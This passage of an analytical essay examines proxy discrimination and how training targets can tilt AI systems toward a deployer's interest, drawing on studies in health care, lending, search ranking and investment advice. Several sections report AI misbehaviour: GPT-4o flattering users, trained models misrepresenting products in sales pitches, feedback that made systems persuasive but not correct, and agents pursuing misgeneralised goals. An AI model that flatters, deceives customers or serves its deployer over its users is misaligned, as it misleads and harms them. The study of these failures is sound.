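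In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) count a program as using a proxy only if some step in its calculation is associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. Suppose a bank operates in a city with two white postcodes and two Black ones. It uses a proxy for race if it lends only in the two white postcodes, but not if it lends in one white and one Black postcode, even though it could work out everyone's race from the same data. Weerts and colleagues make a similar point about photographs, from which a program could probably predict skin colour whether or not it does so.

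The association has to run both ways. Datta and colleagues measure it as

association = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X,Z)

Here X is the result of the step and Z is the protected attribute. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Z, H(Z|X) is the reverse, and H(X,Z) is the total uncertainty about both. If the four postcodes are equally large and completely segregated, "lives in a white postcode" scores 1, while "lives in one of the two chosen postcodes" scores 0 because one of the two is white and the other Black. The full postcode scores 0.5, because postcode determines race but race doesn't determine postcode. In a city with 1,024 such postcodes, half of them white, the full postcode would score only 0.1. Influence is the chance that replacing the step's result for one person with its result for another person chosen at random changes the output.

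Datta and colleagues let people set the thresholds for both quantities and decide which uses of a proxy are acceptable. They note, for example, that American law has not treated a voluntary attribute such as hairstyle as a proxy for race, however strongly the two correlate. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies* (2018) similarly allows inputs justified by business necessity.

### The hard proxy problem

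The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson uses the term "hard proxy problem" for the problem of explaining when the relation between a feature and a protected group is meaningful. She separates this from the practical problem of keeping proxies out of a program. Her answer is that a feature is a proxy if it picks out the people it does because of a chain of causes that began with discrimination against the group. On her account, the feature doesn't have to correlate with the group today, and she considers the usual focus on correlation a distraction.

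Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, tests Johnson's account on a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. On that account, membership probably isn't a proxy for genetic risk, though it seems an obvious one, because people with such a disease would seek each other out even if nobody had ever discriminated against them. Hellman also considers a view she finds in American constitutional law, that a variable is a proxy only if someone intends to use it as one. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for state jobs, at a time when nearly 98 per cent of veterans were men, because the legislature had not adopted it to exclude women. By that standard, programs that learn from data would almost never use proxies.

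Hellman concludes that each of these accounts matches one way people use the word, and that no further fact could show which is correct. She argues that when people test a definition on examples, they are really asking whether the law should treat the feature as if it were the protected attribute. That depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects the attribute. She thinks race and sex are protected because decisions based on them tend to express contempt. On this view, attendance at a women's college is a proxy for sex, and postcode is a plausible proxy for race. Being the first in one's family to graduate is not a proxy for race, even when a university favours such applicants in order to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman doesn't defend this theory in the paper, and someone with a different theory would have a different list of proxies. Still, her diagnosis explains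 why the dispute has lasted, since the people proposing definitions want them for different purposes.

### Three cases

The definitions give different results when applied to the same variables. Two of the cases below come from lending, where the missing variable is the applicant's race. In the third, a broker trains a program on past sales to predict which fund a customer will buy, and leaves its own revenue out of the data. Funds often sell the same portfolio in several fee classes, some of which pay the broker more than others, and in the past the broker's staff promoted the classes that paid best. The law does not protect revenue as it protects race, but revenue takes the place of the protected attribute here because it should not influence the advice.

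| Definition of a proxy | Postcode in lending | Credit score in lending | Fund's fee class in advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates with the missing variable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts because of the missing variable (Prince and Schwarcz) | In part | Probably not | Yes |
| The missing variable helps to cause it (Kilbertus and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-way association and influence (Datta and colleagues) | Depends on how the program groups postcodes | Only with a low threshold | Yes |
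| A history of discrimination explains it (Johnson) | Yes | Plausibly | No |
| Somebody chose it for that purpose | Only if the lender did | Only if the lender did | Only if the broker did |

Prince and Schwarcz count a postcode as a proxy for race if its predictive power comes "at least in part" from its link with race. Hellman takes them to require that all of it does, and offers the postcode as a counterexample. It also reflects wealth and income, so it would still predict repayment among people of the same race. But by their definition, the postcode is a proxy to the extent that it loses weight when race is added to the model. In the formula, if β is 0.6 and γδ is 0.4, two fifths of the postcode's weight comes from the missing variable. One can still object, with Johnson, that past discrimination also explains much of the difference in wealth, so controlling for race in this way understates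 how much the postcode reflects discrimination.

A credit score correlates with race too. In insurance, critics say that it stands in for race or income, but Prince and Schwarcz think that much of the evidence points instead to the score measuring how careful people are. The case that the score predicts for reasons other than race is even stronger in lending, because the score largely summarises how the applicant has repaid earlier debts. It is therefore probably not a proxy under their definition. Causal definitions are more likely to count it as one. Hellman suggests that race affects income through discrimination in employment and through schooling, and the same reasoning extends to credit scores. These facts don't settle whether a lender should remove the score. Measuring how much the use of such variables changes what borrowers pay is a separate task that requires lending records.

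The fee class shows how closely some definitions of a proxy are tailored to race and sex. The fee class determines the broker's revenue, which is the reverse of the causal direction that Kilbertus and colleagues require, unless one goes further back and says that the fund company created the class to reward brokers. Johnson's account doesn't apply either, because the chain of causes doesn't begin with discrimination against any group. Yet the program recommends the expensive class because the broker used to profit from selling it, and a customer would want to know that.

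Suppose the same broker instead trains the program to predict what customers earn after fees. High fees reduce those earnings, so the program learns to steer customers away from the expensive classes. The correlation between fee class and revenue hasn't changed. But on Prince and Schwarcz's definition, fee class is no longer a proxy for revenue, because it now predicts those earnings directly, as the gene test predicts sickle-cell anaemia. The test proposed by Datta and colleagues would still flag it, because fee class is still associated with revenue and still influences the program's output. A person would have to notice that this influence benefits the customer.

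If a variable is a proxy only when somebody intends it to be, none of the three variables has to be a proxy. But a customer whom the program steers into the more expensive class pays the same fee whether or not anybody intended it. For investment advice, it seems better to follow Hellman's method without her theory of contempt, and to ask why anyone objects to a firm's interest influencing its advice. If they object because customers should get advice that serves them, then a fee class that shifts the advice towards the broker's revenue and away from the customer's benefit acts as a proxy for the forbidden variable, whatever its history.

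### If almost everything correlates

A firm might object that almost any two facts about people correlate at least slightly, so a determined critic will find a proxy in any program. Tschantz warns that an auditor could go "proxy fishing", trying one measure of association and one subgroup after another until they find an association. He concludes that "proxy discrimination" refers to a cluster of concerns, and that anyone who wants to define and eliminate it precisely must either narrow the idea artificially or "disallow almost all classification".

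The omitted-variable formula answers part of this. A correlation between x and the missing variable z means only that δ isn't zero, but the weight x picks up is γδ. If z has no bearing on the target, γ is zero and x picks up no weight, however strong the correlation. If δ is 0.05 and γ is 0.2, x picks up a weight of 0.01, which nobody would notice. Most correlations that an auditor could find by fishing are harmless in this way.

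Small weights can add up to a large effect because training sets the sign of each one to improve the program's prediction. A hundred tiny contributions can therefore all push the prediction the same way, whereas chance errors from many sources tend to cancel. Any test that examines variables one at a time can miss this. Datta and colleagues adopted their two-way measure partly because almost any protected attribute can be predicted from enough inputs combined, so a one-way measure would flag most programs. They acknowledge that their search can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong influence.

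A better reply to the objection is to ask how much of the missing variable's effect comes back through all the remaining variables together, rather than which of them are proxies. A single number for the whole program makes it harder to search through variables until one looks like a proxy, and it includes the weak signals. Tschantz describes a similar policy at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces American employment discrimination law. It brings a disparate impact case only if the employer's selection process as a whole produces a disparity. But a total can also hide a proxy's effect. In one of Datta and colleagues' examples, a bank masks the link between race and approval by also approving people who have shown little interest in borrowing and are unlikely to accept.

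The objection also creates a problem for anyone who relies on unchosen data. If almost everything correlates with everything else, then data about customers almost certainly contain something that correlates with the deployer's revenue, even if nobody put it there. That alone doesn't make the system slanted, because δ is only one factor in the product. The other factor, γ, depends on what the firm trains the system to predict.

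## How an objective can carry the deployer's interest

Before a firm can train a system on its data, somebody has to choose the target. If a brokerage trained one program to predict trades and another to predict customers' savings, the two would give different advice, even if both learned from the same log. Step 3 of the argument omits this choice when it goes from data that don't favour the deployer to an objective that doesn't favour it.

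The decision would matter less if firms could train on exactly what they want. But no log has a column for good advice or for need, so developers choose a recorded quantity that usually goes with it:

target = intended quantity + gap

A program that learns to predict the target accurately also learns to predict the gap, to the extent that the gap varies with something in the inputs. If the gap is pure noise, there is no pattern to learn.

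### Cost in place of illness

The best-documented case comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial software programs to find very sick patients and give them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest, whose developers had left race out of the inputs.

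Outsiders can rarely see how a commercial program works, but for this one Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs, the target, the scores and the patients' later health records. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White people who were patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for the scheme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

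If the scores measured need, Black and White patients with the same score would be about equally ill. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

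The program was trained to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues mention possible reasons including transport, work, mistrust of doctors and doctors' own prejudices, but their data could not separate them. Whatever the reasons, Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, so an accurate forecast of cost had to understate how ill Black patients were.

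To find out how much the target mattered, they trained three new programs on the same data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients each program put in the top 3 per cent.

| Target | Black patients in the top group | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
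| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three programs were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill ones, and a developer could have defended any of the targets. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first program and the last. The company that made the original program repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of health and cost, but kept the same sample, inputs and training method, the excess fell by 84 per cent to 7,758.

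Human review made much less difference. The hospital's doctors could use their own judgement in enrolling patients, and 19.2 per cent of the patients in the scheme were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band 26.9 per cent.

Obermeyer and colleagues don't accuse anyone of choosing cost as the target to harm Black patients or enrich hospitals. Insurers record costs carefully, the scheme existed partly to save money, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies used the same target. Still, payers worry about cost and patients worry about illness. The study measured how the choice between them affected patients, but not whether the hospital benefited. It is therefore strong evidence that a reasonable-looking target can bias a system, but weaker evidence that the bias will favour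 the deployer.

### The house fund

The deployer's possible gain is easier to see in investment advice. The SEC pointed out that a chatbot trained to mimic a firm's past conversations with investors "may inherit any tendency to act on conflicts already present" in them. An invented example shows how this can happen even if the customers had no preference for the firm's product.

Suppose a brokerage has records of 10,000 conversations. In each one, a broker pitched one of two equally suitable funds, the firm's own "house fund" or a rival's. The brokers had learned about the house fund in their training, so they pitched it 80 per cent of the time. Customers accepted 30 per cent of the pitches for each fund.

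| | House fund | Rival fund |
|---|---|---|
| Pitches | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Purchases | 2,400 | 600 |
| Purchases per conversation | 24% | 6% |
| Purchases per pitch | 30% | 30% |

The firm now trains a model to predict which fund a customer will buy. The chance of a purchase is the chance that a broker pitches the fund times the chance that the customer accepts, which is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for the house fund and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 for the rival. The model therefore scores the house fund four times as high. The scores correctly predict what these customers will buy from these brokers, but they are worthless as advice because the whole difference comes from how often the brokers pitch each fund.

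A compliance officer might delete the column of fund fees so that the model can't take the firm's revenue into account. The ranking would stay the same, because the model never used the fees. Collecting ten times as many conversations of the same kind wouldn't change the ratio either, since 24,000 purchases against 6,000 is still four to one. Changing the target to acceptance per pitch does help, because the two funds then score equally.

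The same records supported both answers. They favoured the house fund in one sense, because it appears in them four times as often, but they also showed that customers liked the funds equally. Almost any sales record is slanted in some sense, and the firm can't know whether the slant matters until it has chosen a target. This counts against defending step 3 by saying that the records were already slanted and the fault therefore lies in step 2.

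Acceptance per pitch could still favour the house fund. If brokers saved it for their keenest customers, 40 per cent might accept it, and the new target would favour it by four to three. The firm could avoid this by choosing the fund at random in some conversations, and it would be wise to start early. If the firm lets its first model choose the pitches, and the model always picks the top-ranked fund, the next 10,000 conversations will contain about 3,000 purchases of the house fund and none of the rival. Because no broker will have pitched the rival, nobody will be able to calculate from those conversations how often customers accept it.

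The arithmetic would favour the rival's fund if the brokers had happened to pitch it more often. The house fund is more likely to benefit because a firm's staff usually know its own products better and often earn more from selling them.

### Factors that track profit

A target can also carry the firm's interest when it isn't obviously connected to the firm's products. The SEC mentioned factors that "may correlate with" the firm's interest but gave no example. A dispute over Amazon's search results provides one, although that case is closer to deliberate design than to an accident.

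According to The Wall Street Journal's *Amazon Changed Search Algorithm in Ways That Boost Its Own Products* (2019), Amazon's retail executives wanted the company's search engine to give more weight to profitable items. The engine ranked products by more than a hundred variables, such as delivery speed and recent sales, and profit had never been one of them. The newspaper's anonymous sources said Amazon's lawyers rejected a proposal to add profit because European regulators had recently fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

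The executives then turned to the tests that Amazon ran on every proposed change to the ranking. Engineers tried each new variable on some shoppers for several weeks and compared the results with a control group's. They had always looked at measures such as the number of items sold. The sources said the engineers now also had to look at profit, and that a review committee sent back variables that lowered it. One source called the variables that got through "proxies" for profit, though an outsider who read the finished formula might not have been able to tell that they served that purpose.

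An Amazon spokeswoman denied to The Wall Street Journal that the company had added profitability to its criteria for ranking search results. The company said it had for many years considered long-term profitability when testing new features, but didn't decide on that measure alone. It also said it had recently made same-day deliveries easier to find even though this hurt profits. The two accounts agree that profit was not a ranking variable and that Amazon looked at it in testing. They differ on whether looking at profit was new and how much it counted, and nobody outside the company could check either point.

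Simple arithmetic shows that the method would work, whatever happened at Amazon. Suppose engineers propose many new variables whose effects on sales and profit are independent and normally distributed around zero. If the committee approves every variable that raises sales, the approved variables leave profit unchanged on average. If it also rejects every variable that lowers profit, the approved variables raise profit by an average of 0.8 standard deviations each, and these gains add up with each round.

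Now suppose that the committee never looks at profit, but that the effects on sales and profit have a correlation of 0.3. Selecting for sales alone then raises profit by about 0.24 standard deviations per approved variable. The firm's interest has still shaped the ranking, although nobody has done anything an investigator could object to. It did so through its correlation with something the system uses, which is also how a missing variable affects a prediction.

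However, a ranking that earns the firm more is not necessarily slanted. Shoppers may buy more because it shows them better products. The Journal's sources accepted that the new variables might be good for customers, and did not know how much Amazon's own brands had gained. The ranking would be slanted only if it moved profitable items ahead of others that would have served the shopper as well or better. Sales figures can't show whether it did, because shoppers mostly buy what they see first.

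### Approval as a target

Later in a chatbot's training, the target is usually people's approval of its answers, and people can approve of answers that don't benefit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

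In April 2025 OpenAI, which both makes and deploys ChatGPT, withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot at the time. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

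Adding user feedback as a reward signal seemed sensible because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

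The checks before the launch relied on similar evidence. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company launched the update because the trial users had responded well. It finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began to restore the old version on Monday.

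The episode bears on step 3 because a company that sells a chatbot gains when users enjoy it and come back, so a target based on users' approval is also, roughly, a target based on the deployer's success. Where a pleasing answer differs from a helpful one, such a target favours the pleasing one. OpenAI doesn't say that it wanted to keep people on ChatGPT for longer, and it published no figures on whether they stayed and no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal. Favouring pleasing answers may not serve the deployer for long. The update embarrassed OpenAI and lasted only a few days, perhaps because flattery is easy to notice. Users would find it harder to notice if a chatbot made them slightly too confident about their investments.

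El and Zou (2025) report a controlled test in *Moloch's Bargain*. They gave two small language models, Llama and Qwen, true descriptions of electronic products and had them write competing sales pitches. Another language model played twenty customers with different personalities, who chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning pitches, and in one version of the experiment also on the customers' comments.

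After training with the simpler method, Llama's new pitches beat its old ones 56.3 per cent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent. After training with the comments, the new pitches won 55.9 per cent of the time, and misrepresentation rose to 2.60 per cent. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the first figure comes from the simpler method and the second from training with comments. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase in a small number, from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Qwen, trained by the simpler method, sold hardly any more than before, while its misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent. Real people also preferred the pitches of the Llama model trained with comments, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

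These effects are modest, and they don't all point the same way. When El and Zou trained Llama to write popular social media posts, it spread less disinformation than before. But nobody had rewarded the models for misrepresenting products. They came to do so because exaggerated pitches won a little more often, and El and Zou report that such behaviour appeared even when they told models to stick to the truth.

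### When the target is right

Suppose a brokerage avoids all these problems. It pays independent experts to rate its past recommendations, and the experts make no mistakes. The house fund was the cheapest suitable fund throughout the period, so every top-rated recommendation is for the house fund. A program that learns to recommend the cheapest suitable fund will get a perfect score on these records, and so will one that learns to recommend the house fund. Their recommendations will differ only when a rival cuts its fees enough to become the cheapest suitable fund.

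Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues something that merely accompanied the intended goal during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the target itself is an imperfect substitute for the intended goal, as cost was for illness. In the standard example, from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went skilfully to the place where it used to be.

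*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general result that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may leave it with the wrong one. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. In practice, training data are seldom perfectly ambiguous, so it matters how many examples must distinguish the two goals before the agent learns the right one.

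Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, showed how an agent that learns from rewards can finish training with the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of training cases in which the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. An agent that pursues the wrong goal gets the best possible score in all the other cases, so it loses at most α on average. In practice, training ends with a score within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent with the wrong goal can score well enough to count as fully trained. For example, if α is 1 per cent and the final score is within 2 per cent of the best, the developer can't tell from the score which goal the agent has learned.

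They also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else. In a second task, the cheese was usually on a dish, and placing it elsewhere in 1 per cent of the mazes was enough to teach the mouse to look for cheese rather than dishes. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun. No single percentage seems safe for every task.

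Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better by letting a second program choose the mazes in which the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible result, mostly those with the cheese away from the corner. It was then enough for such mazes to make up 1 per cent of the original supply. The method failed in some of the harder settings, and it assumes that somebody can produce the informative cases and reward the right behaviour in them. For the brokerage, this means deliberately finding or inventing customers for whom the house fund is a bad choice, which a firm relying on unchosen data has no reason to do.

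When the training data fit two goals equally well, something else must determine which one a model learns. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this in language models of up to 110 billion parameters. The models worked as clerks in an imaginary port, where they assigned crews to trading voyages. A clerk could follow a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules and ignores price, or could hire the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues first trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and others on documents about clerks who save money. Then they trained all of the models on the same 8,192 assignments, in which the crew chosen under the charter was always also the cheapest.

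Baines and colleagues tested the largest models on new voyages where the charter and the price disagreed. Those trained on documents about the charter followed it 90 per cent of the time, while those trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The 8,192 assignments favoured neither rule, yet models trained on them ended up with opposite objectives. This is close to a direct counterexample to step 3 if one looks only at the last stage of training. The training data as a whole were far from neutral, because the researchers had written the earlier documents to instil one motive or the other. A deployer that adapts a licensed model with its own records is in a similar position, because it sees its own data but not the data the maker used earlier.

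Among the models that had read only unrelated text before the assignments, a smaller one followed the charter in just 22 per cent of the disagreements. It had never seen the charter, and comparing prices is easier than working out a set of rules from examples, so this result is not enough to conclude that language models favour profit. It does suggest that when the data fit more than one rule, a model may settle on whichever is easier to learn. A firm's own product or price may well be easier to recognise than a customer's interest.

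A few informative examples had a large effect in either direction. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 assignments, or 2 per cent, with ones in which the clerk violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew, the charter-trained model's adherence fell from 90 to 13 per cent. The opposite change cut the money-saving model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 per cent. These results come mainly from one invented task, usually with a single training run for each condition, so the exact figures may not hold for other systems. In ordinary conversation, the charter-trained model that had seen the 164 altered examples still explained the charter and endorsed it about as often as the one that had not. A deployer who only asked the two models about their priorities would have had no reason to suspect that one had largely stopped following the charter.

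## What studies of lending found

A brokerage that doesn't want its revenue to influence its advice could delete revenue from the data. US lenders have long had to do the same with race. The law generally forbids lenders from asking for an applicant's race but requires mortgage lenders to record it, as Kumar, Hines and Dickerson explain in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022). Researchers can therefore check how a mortgage lender's program that never saw anyone's race treats Black and white applicants. For other loans, investigators usually have to estimate race from surnames and addresses.

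### Deleting race, then its correlates

The legal scholar Talia Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that rules about a program's inputs can ensure fair results. She and the economist Jann Spiess tested this belief on simulated borrowers, modelled on real mortgage applicants in Boston. They trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 borrowers with about fifty variables each, and used it to predict defaults among 2,000 others. When they removed race, the differences between its predictions for Black, Hispanic and white borrowers hardly changed. When they also removed the ten variables that correlated most with race, the differences shrank but didn't disappear.

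The program's predictions differed between racial groups because the groups differed in other ways that affected default. Gillis and Spiess built the simulation so that race had no effect of its own on default (γ was zero in the omitted-variable formula), so the program had no such effect to recover from the remaining variables. They also had to invent the defaults, partly from lenders' past approvals, and they warn against reading the results as facts about real borrowers. Their simulation shows that a gap can survive the deletion of race and its closest correlates, even when no remaining variable is a proxy for race.

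Deleting race from the data can widen the gap between groups. Suppose a credit score ignores rent payments, and one group contains many reliable tenants who have never had a mortgage. The score understates how reliable they are. A program that is given each applicant's group can learn to correct for this, but a program without that information has to treat applicants with the same score alike.

### Better predictions and wider rate gaps

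*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) offers a more direct test, using records of 9.4 million American mortgages from 2009 to 2013. The study counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within three years. It compared a random forest with logistic regression, a traditional method that adds up weighted variables. With race excluded, the random forest explained 3.2 per cent of the variation in defaults and the best traditional model explained 2.8 per cent.

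They then simulated a market in which competing lenders used one model or the other to set interest rates, and rejected applicants when no rate would cover the risk. The table shows each group's average interest rate relative to the market average, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Borrowers | Approved, traditional model | Approved, random forest | Rate, traditional model | Rate, random forest |
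|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | +2.2 | +6.0 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | −3.1 | −0.8 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | −8.3 | −9.0 |
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | −10.8 | −12.3 |

The random forest approved more people in every group, and it narrowed the approval gap between Black and white non-Hispanic borrowers from 12.6 to 11.8 percentage points. In a column for VoxEU, Fuster and colleagues concluded that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups when lenders decide whom to approve. But the gap in interest rates grew from 10.5 to 15 basis points. The riskier borrowers whom the forest approved don't fully explain this increase, because the gap also grew among people whom both models approved. For them, the gap between Black and Hispanic borrowers on one side and white and Asian borrowers on the other rose from about 6 basis points to 9.

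A more accurate model spreads its predictions out, so some borrowers look safer than before and others riskier. Fuster and colleagues describe two ways this can affect racial groups differently. First, suppose the risk of default rises steeply at very low credit scores. A straight line understates the risk there and a curve doesn't, so people with very low scores pay more under the flexible model, and a group with many such people loses more than others, even though race itself plays no part. Second, in what they call triangulation, suppose race has its own effect on default, and the riskier group has the same average as everyone else on some variable but more people at both extremes. A straight line can't use that variable to infer race, but a flexible model can associate its extreme values with the riskier group.

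Fuster and colleagues measured how much of the random forest's advantage the traditional model could gain by including borrowers' race. On the share of variation explained, race and its interactions with other variables accounted for about 8 per cent of the improvement and the more flexible method for 92 per cent. The split depends on the measure and on whether race or the flexible method is added first. On precision, the share of predicted defaults that really are defaults, race and its interactions accounted for 31 per cent of the improvement when added first, while race accounted for 6 per cent when added last. In the published version (2022), Fuster and colleagues still attribute the wider gaps in interest rates mainly to flexibility.

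Their other results help to explain why triangulation mattered so little. Adding race to the simplest model, which already had the other variables, raised the share of variation it explained only from 2.45 to 2.46 per cent, so γ was small. The other variables also predicted race poorly, explaining about 6 per cent of the variation in whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic with the simplest model and 8 per cent with the forest. By the same reasoning as for the postcode and the hundred weak signals, a model without race would have recovered roughly that share of any separate effect of race. A lender with postcodes or shopping records, which Fuster and colleagues didn't use, could recover much more.

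The records cover only mortgages that lenders had made, so they don't show how rejected applicants would have repaid, and the rates come from a simulated market. Still, the study is the best evidence that a neutral-looking improvement can widen a gap without relying much on proxies. A lender that checked its random forest only for proxies might have found little sign of the problem.

In 2007, the Federal Reserve matched a national sample of credit records with Social Security data on race. According to Kumar and colleagues, the Federal Reserve then accepted that ordinary credit scores affect groups differently but denied that the variables behind them act as proxies for race. They caution that this conclusion depends on the Federal Reserve's own definition of a proxy.

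### Programs and loan officers

Borrowers may care more about whether a program treats them better than a loan officer would. *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional mortgage lenders with fintech lenders, which process applications largely by computer. It used loans that the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had turned into securities or that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had insured. These bodies bear most of the loss if a borrower defaults, and they charge lenders for that risk by known criteria. A lender therefore has little reason to charge borrowers who are alike on those criteria differently for credit risk.

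Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers of equal risk, which cost them over $450 million a year in total. On loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap was about as large at fintech lenders as at others. On FHA loans it was smaller at fintech lenders, both for loans made between 2009 and 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. An earlier draft of the study also reported smaller disparities in approval at fintech lenders. Removing the loan officer thus seems to have helped some borrowers and made no difference to others.

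If default risk doesn't explain the gaps, the pursuit of profit might. A lender earns more by charging higher rates to customers who are unlikely to compare offers, and a program trained to raise profits could learn to recognise such customers without knowing anyone's race. Bartlett and colleagues found that the gaps were especially large in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. That finding would fit this explanation if those residents have fewer lenders to choose from, but it doesn't prove the explanation.

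Researchers also dispute whether interest rates are the right thing to compare. American borrowers can pay an upfront charge, called discount points, in return for a lower rate. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo examined FHA loans for which they knew the rate, points and fees, and found that differences in points offset the racial gaps in rates. On their account, lenders offered everyone the same combinations of rates and points, and minority borrowers more often chose a higher rate and a smaller upfront payment. A study co-written by the economist Daniel Shoag used proprietary data and found little or no gap in the terms that fintech lenders gave Black and Hispanic borrowers, after adjusting for loan size and the factors that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac use in pricing. The trade magazine National Mortgage Professional reported the study under the headline *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial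 Bias In Lending*. That is stronger than one study of proprietary data can support, given that Bartlett and colleagues found similar gaps at both kinds of lender on the same class of loan.

The strongest evidence in favour of automation comes from the Paycheck Protection Program, under which private lenders made loans to small businesses during the pandemic and the US government bore the risk. Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated fintech lenders, particularly in places with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their own processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. Differences in where firms applied, in their existing bank relationships or in fraud could not fully account for this. Automation made small loans worthwhile for banks, let them serve firms farther away, and reduced the opportunity for employees'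 prejudice to affect lending.

These lenders had no default risk to predict, however, so their programs were unlikely to learn proxies. Howell and colleagues compared automated processing with human discretion, which is a different experiment from removing race from a model that predicts risk. Their result does show that critics of automated lending have to consider what the program replaces, because a program that produces a racial gap may still be an improvement on a loan officer who produces a larger one.

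### When the file is thin

Some gaps come from missing information rather than proxies. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less accurately for groups that lenders have traditionally underserved. They traced this mainly to thin credit files, which contain few accounts or a short history, rather than to how well the scoring formula fits each group. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would remove about half of the disparity in mortgage approvals.

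A made-up example shows how noise alone can produce a gap in approval rates. Suppose that true creditworthiness has the same bell-shaped distribution in two groups. The typical error in a credit file is half as large as the typical difference between people in the first group, and equal to it in the second. A careful lender trusts noisy files less, so it moves its estimates for those applicants closer to the average. If it approves only people it estimates to be at least half a standard deviation above average, it will approve 29 per cent of the first group and 24 per cent of the second. If it lowers the cutoff to half a standard deviation below average, it will approve 71 per cent of the first group and 76 per cent of the second. The extra noise therefore lowers the second group's approval rate when the lender is strict and raises it when the lender is lenient. In both cases, the lender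 is worse at telling reliable applicants from unreliable ones in the second group.

Deleting more variables would remove information from credit files that already contain little. One remedy is to collect information that the files lack, such as education or rent payments, but these new variables may themselves be proxies for protected traits.

### Three years inside one lender

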